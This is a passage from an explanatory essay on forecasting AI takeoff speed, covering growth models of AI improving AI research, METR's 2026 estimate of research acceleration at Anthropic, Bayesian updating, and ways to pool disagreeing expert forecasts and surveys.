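The result is probably better evidence about when powerful AI will arrive than about how fast takeoff will be. Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that fast takeoff has a 50 per cent chance if such AI arrives by 2040 and about 23 per cent if it arrives later. With Christiano's probabilities, her overall credence in fast takeoff then rises from 30 to 34 per cent. A separate ratio for the medal should cover only its evidence about takeoff beyond its effect on timing. A ratio of 1.05 would add about one more percentage point.

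## Deriving a probability from growth models

The likelihood ratio of 1.2 for AI that improves AI was little more than a guess about the strength of the feedback. A growth model expresses that feedback as an equation. A forecaster can then estimate each quantity in the equation, state how uncertain she is about it, and calculate the probability of an intelligence explosion.

### The basic equation

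Let *A* be the capability of AI systems, measured for example by how much research they can do on a given stock of computers. Better systems do better research, so the rate of improvement depends on *A*:

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*

The constant *k* sets the speed at the start, and *r* sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of improvement, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If it is above 1, each takes less time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes a year:

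| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 2 | half | 2.0 years |

When *r* is 2, the doublings take a year, six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into two years. The curve becomes vertical at the two-year mark, which mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone expects infinite capability, but people who use the equation think it could describe a large part of the growth before it stops applying.

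Crossing 1 makes little difference at first. Ten doublings take about 12 years if *r* is 0.95 and about 9 if it is 1.05.

### Where *r* comes from

Most recent models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress:

rate of improvement = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive they are. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential.

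AI changes this because the technology can do the research. Suppose AI does all of it, and the amount of AI labour is the computing power available, *C*, times the efficiency of the software, *A*. Replacing *L* with *C* × *A* gives:

rate of improvement = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

So *r* is 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β (λ/β > 1). Better software then adds research labour faster than it uses up the easy ideas, and progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of computers, which would be a software-only singularity.

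We can estimate the ratio λ/β from past growth rates. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which puts the ratio at 1, on the border. Other estimates in the paper put efficiency growth between 1.5-fold and tenfold a year. If effort still triples, those imply ratios from about 0.4 to 2.1.

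### Explosions that never go vertical

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the usual equation leaves out an important possibility: growth that outpaces every exponential but stays finite at every date. In that equation, capability becomes infinite at a finite date whenever *r* is above 1. If capability *A* instead improves at a rate of *A* times the logarithm of *A*, it squares over each period of a fixed length, going for example from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Ord thinks this could happen if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each contributed more as their number grew.

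He then considers how long one round of the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. Someone, or some AI, has to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can improve the next one. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite in that time, however large the gains are. The curve can become vertical only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

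Suppose capability doubles in each round, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take just under two years. If no round can be shorter than three months, they take three and a half years. With that limit, growth is faster than exponential for the first three rounds, then settles into a doubling every three months.

Ord finds a similar sequence plausible for AI. Progress would speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, continue at a fast but constant percentage rate, and then level off near some limit. That limit might be well below the highest intelligence physically possible, for example because the necessary training data is missing.

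Ord gives no probability of an explosion, and his argument makes one harder to calculate. Whether the curve goes vertical depends on its whole future course, so measuring *r* over a year or two gives only limited evidence. But takeoff can be fast even if the curve never goes vertical. As Ord points out, AI that made research ten times faster, with no further feedback, would still deliver a decade of progress every year.

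### How strong is the loop now?

Jones's equation with *L* replaced by *C* × *A* describes a later stage, because people still do much of AI research. For the current stage, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the ratio of research returns to difficulty, the effect of capability on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capability. If the product exceeds 1, AI progress can keep accelerating even if human labour and computing power don't grow.

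They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If the ratio is 1, the product passes 1 when each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

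The actual productivity gain per point seems to have been lower. Engineers at Anthropic reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. That works out to about 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, although it is getting stronger.

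That conclusion is quite fragile. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is their highest estimate, the ratio is about 2.1. The threshold then drops from 15 to about 7 per cent a point, so the same 9 per cent would be enough.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could stall. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computing use by a factor of a million would only halve the total. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without improving much at work that is harder to grade. Capability would then rise sharply on some measures while world output hardly changed.

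In a July note about this work, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the numerical estimates as "very loose". The note gives no probability of an explosion. METR concludes that none of the possible bottlenecks has overwhelming evidence behind it, so nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### From a range of inputs to a probability

The forecaster gets a probability by replacing each single estimate with a distribution. Suppose her best guess for the ratio λ/β is 1.2, and she is 90 per cent sure that the true value is within a factor of three of that, from 0.4 to 3.6. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the ratio has a 61 per cent chance of exceeding 1.

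A ratio above 1 isn't enough for an explosion, because AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well research labour can replace computing power, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. One version of its model implies that labour can replace computing power well enough to allow an explosion, but the version that accounts for the growing size of the largest AI models implies that it can't. Ege Erdil and others doubt that software alone could drive a singularity. If the ratio exceeds 1, the forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that computing power is not a bottleneck. If both conditions hold, she gives an 80 per cent chance that the limits of software are far enough away to allow a large explosion.

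Multiplying gives 0.61 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 29 per cent. She could easily have ended up elsewhere:

| Illustrative inputs | Ratio above 1 | No compute bottleneck | Limits far off | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 61% | 60% | 80% | 29% |
| Best guess for the ratio is 0.8 | 37% | 60% | 80% | 18% |
| Best guess for the ratio is 1.5 | 73% | 60% | 80% | 35% |
| Computing power probably a bottleneck | 61% | 30% | 80% | 15% |
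| Computing power almost certainly no bottleneck | 61% | 90% | 80% | 44% |
| Everything less favourable | 37% | 40% | 60% | 9% |
| Everything more favourable | 73% | 80% | 90% | 53% |

More data can raise the probability of an explosion even if the best guess stays the same. If she kept 1.2 as her best guess for the ratio but became 90 per cent sure that the true value was within a factor of 1.5 of it, the chance of the ratio exceeding 1 would rise from 61 to 77 per cent, and the product would rise to 37 per cent.

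The result also doesn't distinguish between ratios above 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 but *r* is only 1.1. If the first doubling then takes a year, ten doublings take 7.5 years, and if the first takes a month, they take 7.5 months. So the speed of takeoff depends heavily on how much faster research is going when the explosion begins, which the ratio doesn't measure.

Davidson and Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, included this initial speed in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), along with the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated a probability of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. Because they asked how much progress would fit into a year,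 rapid growth could meet these thresholds even if it soon levelled off, and growth that approached infinity slowly might not meet them.

Both figures are conditional on AI becoming able to fully automate AI research. If someone gives that an 80 per cent chance, for example, her unconditional probabilities are 48 and 16 per cent. Neither figure is directly comparable with Christiano's 30 per cent or with Davidson's own 2023 estimates for the automation of the economy. Three years of AI progress in one year would be a rapid capability takeoff, but world output might still take four years to double.

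### The surprise of November 2026

A real test of such models came in November 2026, after METR had sent staff into the AI company Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

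METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

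If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, it alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reached the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, and maintain the AI Futures Model, a detailed simulation that draws its inputs at random from the forecasters' beliefs and tracks how automation speeds up research. Less than three months earlier, the model had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4 per cent, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive.

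Kokotajlo had earlier given a 50 per cent chance that, before 2029, AI systems doing research would be worth more to a company than the best human team working without AI. After the group revised its forecasts, all the forecasters expected this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards through a growth model to explain why doubling the pace of AI progress is such a large effect. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two or three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four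 to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now need to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

These estimates support each other less than they seem to, because people aren't good at judging how much AI helps them. But if Cotra is roughly right, the loop contains much more AI labour than a doubling suggests. She says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

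### The redacted evidence

Readers can't check most of the argument for these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the inputs a growth model needs most.

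Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outsider has to treat METR's judgement as the evidence and ask how reliable it is.

There are reasons both to trust the assessment and to treat it with caution. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. Anthropic invited the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). It had a commercial reason to make its progress look fast, though its chief executive was also publicly calling for a slowdown.

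### Evidence for a smaller acceleration

METR's own estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fitted a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A bigger model can cause a jump like that without any help from AI systems doing research.

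An earlier speed-up probably did have another cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes vertical, on four measures of AI capability. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fitted them best, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact growth rate. The three measures also mostly covered mathematics and programming. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

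A change of method can therefore double the pace without any self-sustaining feedback. In the basic equation, it would raise *k* and leave *r* unchanged. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a quantity like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

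### How far to trust a surprised model

When something happens that a model made very improbable, either an unlikely event has occurred or the model is wrong. A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to compare these two explanations, but only if she says what she would believe if the model were wrong.

Suppose she was 70 per cent confident that the AI Futures Model was roughly right, and that the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more was 4 per cent under that model and 20 per cent under her alternative. The likelihood ratio is then 4 divided by 20, or 0.2. This lowers her odds on the model from 7:3 to 1.4:3, and her confidence in it from 70 to 32 per cent.

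If her alternative had also given the speed-up only a 4 per cent chance, the surprise would have left her confidence in the model unchanged. Many other people were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Before METR's assessment, Todd had judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI's help to researchers was noticeable but probably too small to cause a large acceleration. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. The surprise counts against the model compared with forecasts like Mowshowitz's, but hardly at all compared with forecasts like Greenblatt's.

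METR could also be mistaken. Suppose it had a 60 per cent chance of reporting such a figure if AI really had sped up progress by 1.7 or more, and a 10 per cent chance if it hadn't. The probability of the report is then:

- if the model is right, 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.12
- if the alternative is right, 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

The likelihood ratio is now 0.6 instead of 0.2, so her confidence in the model falls only to 58 per cent. This difference matters because the redactions leave outsiders with little evidence for estimating how often METR would report a speed-up that wasn't there.

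Lifland and colleagues also updated their forecast within the model by keeping only the simulated histories that matched the new figure. In those histories, the median arrival date for AI good enough to replace the human researchers was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering is the right way to update if the model's equations are correct and only its inputs were wrong. If the equations are wrong, the few remaining histories may match the data only because unusual inputs cancel the error, and their predictions for 2027 could be badly wrong. The group listed possible faults in its model but reached no firm conclusion about which was responsible.

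The choice of equations can make a large difference. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a simplified version of the same model, with eight parameters, in METR's *Notes*. It predicted that AI would automate 99 per cent of AI research in about 2032.

### Why a model's probability is not a credence

A model's probability assumes that the model is right. To turn it into a credence, the forecaster has to average it with the probability she would give if the model were wrong, weighting each by how likely she thinks that case is. Before the report, she had 70 per cent confidence in the AI Futures Model. With a probability of 4 per cent for a speed-up of 1.7 or more if the model was right, and 20 per cent if it was wrong, her credence should have been 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20, or about 9 per cent. This is more than twice the model's figure, although she mostly trusted the model. When a model makes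 an event very improbable, most of a sensible credence in that event can come from the possibility that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues likewise publish overall forecasts separately from the model's results.

The same applies to the 29 per cent for an intelligence explosion. Suppose she is 60 per cent confident that multiplying those three factors is a good way to think about the question. If it isn't, she might put the probability as low as 5 per cent, because most technologies run into unforeseen obstacles, or as high as 60, because AI has repeatedly advanced faster than people expected. Her overall credence is then between 19 and 41 per cent.

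METR's estimate gives reasons both to lower and to raise the 30 per cent for fast takeoff. In 2021 Christiano expected people and AI together to do research at twice the old pace well before anything more explosive. Something like that now seems to be happening at Anthropic, which supports his picture of gradually increasing help from AI. But it is happening while the world economy grows at about 3 per cent a year, which leaves less time for a four-year doubling.

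The earlier example of a forecaster who gave early AGI a 40 per cent chance shows how these effects can offset each other. She put fast takeoff at 50 per cent if AGI came early and about 17 per cent if it came late, or 30 per cent overall. If METR's report raises her probability of early AGI to 70 per cent, her overall probability of fast takeoff rises to 40 per cent. For it to stay at 30, the evidence for gradual progress would have to lower her probability of fast takeoff given early AGI from 50 per cent to about 36.

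## How to weigh disagreeing experts

A forecaster who doubts her own growth model can turn to people who have studied the question for years, but they disagree with each other. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in late November, is a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave a software-only singularity a probability of 10–20 per cent over the next three years. He and Patel both put Kokotajlo's figure above 50 per cent. Moving from Erdil's probability to 50 per cent would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of between 4 and 9.

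### Why Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree

Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to support a high credence in a software-only singularity. He means one that continues through many tenfold improvements and delivers about ten years of progress in six months.

He explained why in 2025, when Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu. The two are co-founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. Erdil compared this to an army, which won't get far with excellent leaders and only 100 soldiers. Automated researchers would multiply the labour while the stock of computers stayed nearly fixed. How far progress could then go depends on how well labour can replace computing power, and Erdil pointed out that no one has seen what would happen if the whole industry had a thirtieth of its computers.

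Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their computing power. According to Patel, they expected about a third of their usual progress, which suggests that thought can make up for a lot of missing hardware. Erdil replied that a single researcher with little computing power still learns from others who have more, so the answers may not apply to a whole industry.

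Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a sense of how much depends on this. It uses a standard economic formula in which a number, ρ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose, for illustration, that labour and computing power count equally and both start at 1:

pace of research = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is −0.2, even unlimited labour makes research only about 30 times faster. Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the old pace, which is possible but would take roughly 100,000 times as much labour. If ρ is −0.5, the limit is 4 times, so no amount of labour is enough. If ρ is −0.1, the limit is about 1,000 times. Nobody has measured ρ well enough to choose between these values. The post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* likewise attributes the experts' disagreement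 mainly to a lack of strong evidence.

First, Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that if they don't, it may happen in 2028 or 2029. Second, he thinks progress will then probably speed up a lot, and that weaknesses such as AI's inefficient use of data will soon disappear. If the first step has an 85 per cent chance of happening within three years, for example, the second needs at least a 59 per cent chance for the chance of both to exceed 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he probably disagrees about both steps.

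METR's estimate for Anthropic is a large part of Kokotajlo's evidence. He, Lifland and their colleagues call it the biggest single influence on their November forecasts. They now give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The two men agreed on a lot, although Patel had expected a debate. Both thought their probabilities weren't hugely different, and that either was high enough for the world to need a workable plan. Both wanted the United States to stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary. They disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and Erdil thought it was too early for a pause.

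The event being forecast changes slightly even within this discussion. In his written summary, Patel says Erdil gives around a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion producing AI "more competent than any human expert before 2029", which was then 25 months away. At a constant rate, 20 per cent over 25 months is about 27 per cent over three years, well above the 10–20 per cent that Erdil gave aloud. Neither forecast uses Christiano's test of output doublings.

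### What disagreement tells the people in it

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. David Christensen imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill equally. Each works out the share in her head, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Because they have been equally reliable in the past, he thinks each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in her own.

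Elga, who also argued against imprecise credences, defends a general version called the equal weight view. Before doing the sum, each friend can estimate how likely she is to be right if they disagree. If she considers the other a peer, that estimate is one half, and learning that they do disagree gives her no reason to change it. Elga argues that someone who favoured her own answers would, after many disagreements, reach the absurd conclusion that she was the better judge without having checked any of the bills.

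Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people were judging. Suppose that evidence supports a credence of 20 per cent. One person reads it correctly and says 20, and the other misreads it and says 60. If both move to 40, the person who reasoned well ends up with the same credence as the person who reasoned badly. On Kelly's total evidence view, each person should consider the original evidence together with the fact that somebody else judged it differently, so the one who read it correctly should move less. That seems right about what is reasonable, but it is hard to apply, because both people think they read the evidence correctly.

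Other philosophers think it can be reasonable not to change your credence at all. Peter van Inwagen noticed that David Lewis, who rejected his view of free will, understood all the arguments as well as he did. Van Inwagen wondered whether he had some insight that he couldn't put into words. Lewis could have said the same, so this is a weak reason to keep your credence. A better reason is that thin evidence may allow more than one reasonable credence. A restaurant bill has one correct total, so if two friends get different totals, at least one has made a mistake. But if the evidence about takeoff allows both 15 and 60 per cent, the disagreement doesn't show that the person at 15 has reasoned badly.

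Defenders of the equal weight view also face a problem when other philosophers reject it, because giving those philosophers equal weight would mean losing much of their own confidence in the view. Elga concluded that the view must not apply to disagreements about the view itself.

### Are Erdil and Kokotajlo peers?

It is hard to say whether Erdil or Kokotajlo knows more. Erdil worked on forecasts at Epoch AI before joining Mechanize, and now works at a leading AI company. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and has spent years writing detailed scenarios and checking them against what happened.

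Unlike the friends with the bill, Erdil and Kokotajlo have different evidence. Erdil may know something Kokotajlo doesn't, such as how much AI speeds up research at Google DeepMind. Each therefore has a reason to move towards the other even if neither has made a mistake, because the other's number may reflect facts he hasn't seen. But different evidence can't fully explain their disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI.

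Elga discusses disputes that involve many connected questions, such as the dispute over abortion. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so each already considers the other unreliable in that area. Because neither regards the other as a peer, the equal weight view doesn't require them to compromise. Erdil and Kokotajlo could decline to compromise for the same reason, since they also disagree about bottlenecks and about when AI will automate all work.

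Experts can too easily ignore each other if they judge each other's reliability by the views they disagree about. If Kokotajlo trusts Erdil less because Erdil believes in bottlenecks, he is using one part of their disagreement to decide who can judge the rest. A fairer test would use questions that events have already settled.

Unlike either man, a reader with no view of her own has no estimate to keep, so she needs a way to combine their two numbers into one.

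### Two ways to average

The obvious method, called linear pooling, is to average the experts' probabilities. Another is to take the geometric mean of their odds, which for two experts means multiplying the odds and taking the square root.

Suppose one expert says 1 per cent and the other says 50. The linear average of their probabilities is about 25 per cent. The geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of 1/99 times 1/1, is about 0.1, or a probability of about 9 per cent.

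Suppose one expert says 50 per cent and another says 1 per cent. Linear pooling averages the two, as if each expert were equally likely to be right, so the result can't fall below 25 per cent however sure the second expert is that the event won't happen. Using the geometric mean instead amounts to treating the 1 per cent as a sign of strong evidence. That is sensible if the second expert has such evidence, but a bad mistake if she is just overconfident. If she says zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever anyone else thinks.

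Linear averaging and the geometric mean of odds each have a technical fault that the other lacks. The linear average depends on whether the reader averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the two experts, at 1 and 50 per cent, see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. If they update first, they move to about 4 and 80 per cent, and the linear average is 42 per cent. If the reader averages first and then updates, she gets 58 per cent. The geometric mean of odds gives 29 per cent in either order.

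But the geometric mean can depend on how people list the possibilities. In this invented example, two experts divide their probability among three outcomes:

| Illustrative expert | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 40% |

If the reader pools the odds of fast takeoff against everything else, she gets 25 per cent. If she takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each of the three outcomes and scales the results to add up to 100, she gets 32 per cent for fast takeoff. Linear pooling gives 30 per cent either way. The difference matters for Christiano's test because the test allows for futures with neither kind of takeoff.

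For Erdil and Kokotajlo the choice of formula makes less difference than the vagueness of their answers. Erdil gave a range, and "over 50" could mean 51 or 90:

| Erdil | Kokotajlo (illustrative) | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 15% | 60% | 38% | 34% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

### Experts who share evidence

Averaging always gives a result between the highest and the lowest estimate, but combining evidence need not. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 10 per cent, and so did two experts before each studied the question and arrived at 30. Going from 10 to 30 per cent takes a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. If the experts studied entirely separate evidence, she should apply that ratio twice:

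1/9 × 3.86 × 3.86 = 1.65

Odds of 1.65 are a probability of about 62 per cent, about twice the 30 per cent that each expert gives. If both experts read the same papers and drew the same conclusion, the second expert's opinion adds nothing, and she should stay at 30 per cent. If the experts share half their evidence, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, her probability should be about 46 per cent.

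The starting point matters just as much. If everyone had started at 50 per cent, each expert's 30 would be evidence against the event, and two independent experts together would lower the reader's probability to 16 per cent. So the same two opinions can justify 16, 30 or 62 per cent. An expert who states only a final probability leaves out most of what a reader needs to combine it with anyone else's.

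Extremizing, which means pushing an average forecast away from 50 per cent, rests on a similar idea. Researchers who studied a large geopolitical forecasting tournament in the 2010s found that this often made the crowd's forecasts more accurate. Forecasters who know they are missing information stay near 50 per cent. If each is missing something different, the group together has enough information to justify a more extreme forecast than its average member makes. The usual method is to raise the average odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, an average of 70 per cent becomes 84 per cent, and 30 per cent becomes 16.

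Extremizing takeoff forecasts is risky. The standard formula treats 50 per cent as neutral, so it lowers an average of 30. Someone who thinks the evidence has raised the probability from 10 to 30 should instead raise the average, towards 62. The method also helps less when forecasters have already pooled what they know, and people who forecast AI often read each other's work.

Kokotajlo's own group is a good example. In August 2026, three of its members used the same model to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give these medians and ranges:

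| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters shared a model and an office but still disagreed, most of all about the chance of a long delay. Even so, their judgements aren't independent. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the gain from AI coding help had been doubling every three to four months. Kokotajlo used five months because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer. A reader who averages Kokotajlo's estimate with Lifland's therefore counts part of Lifland's opinion twice. She would do better to ask each forecaster what he thought before he heard from the others.

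After METR's report came out, the whole group expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Most of the change in their forecasts came from that one report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had each reached the same answer independently. Extremizing their combined forecast would count the report several times.

### What surveys of experts have found

Surveys can collect hundreds of opinions, but few have covered takeoff speed. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom gave a short questionnaire to four groups, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked respondents to assume that AI would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to say how likely it was that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point.

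The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 19 per cent. For the same outcome within 30 years, the median was 75 per cent and the mean was 62 per cent. Of about 550 people invited, 170 (31 per cent) replied.

| Group | Replies | Median for two years | Median for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
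| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

The mean is higher than the median because a minority of people gave high answers. Five invented experts who answered 2, 5, 10, 20 and 58 per cent would have the same median of 10 and mean of 19. The median would still be 10 if the last expert had said 99, so it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are, while the mean gives them a lot of influence. Anyone who quotes "what experts think" has to choose between these two figures, and one is nearly twice the other.

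Who replied also affected the results. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a goal that most AI researchers didn't pursue directly at the time, supplied 42 per cent of the replies and gave the highest probabilities. Müller and Bostrom had recruited this group and the philosophers from events they had organised or hosted. Among the 100 most-cited authors, those who replied were much less confident, but 71 didn't reply, and their answers could have moved the group's median almost anywhere. People who find superintelligence silly may well have ignored the questionnaire, though some believers may also have been too busy to reply.

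AI Impacts has run larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2016 it asked a question much like Müller and Bostrom's. The median probability that AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years was again 10 per cent, and the median for a dramatic speed-up in global technological progress over the same period was 20 per cent.

AI Impacts also asked about the intelligence explosion directly. Respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and then said how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents in all, slightly more than half of those asked this question gave the argument at least about an even chance.

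AI researchers seem to put the chance of an intelligence explosion at about 10 per cent or about 50 per cent, depending on the question. Some of that difference is real, because the questions cover different periods, five years and two, and different events, faster technological progress and AI that outclasses everyone. But reading a plausible argument just before answering may push people's estimates up. None of these figures is for the same event as Christiano's 30 per cent.

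The 2023 survey shows more clearly how wording affects forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report a median of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. They attribute the later date to the time it takes to deploy AI in the economy. However, AI Impacts asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, not when they would be deployed. Since occupations consist of tasks, much of the 69-year gap looks like an effect of wording. Even with the definition fixed, different ways of asking moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. For instance, people give later dates when given a year and asked for a probability than when given a probability and asked for a year.

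If wording can move a forecast date by decades, it can surely move a probability of takeoff by 20 percentage points. A careful survey would randomly assign respondents different wordings and report how much the answers varied.

### Why discussion doesn't settle it

If experts disagreed mainly because they had heard different arguments, discussion should bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with a tournament on threats to human survival. For months, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters discussed the questions, earning rewards for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. The two groups hardly converged. At the end, the median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster gave it about 0.4 per cent.

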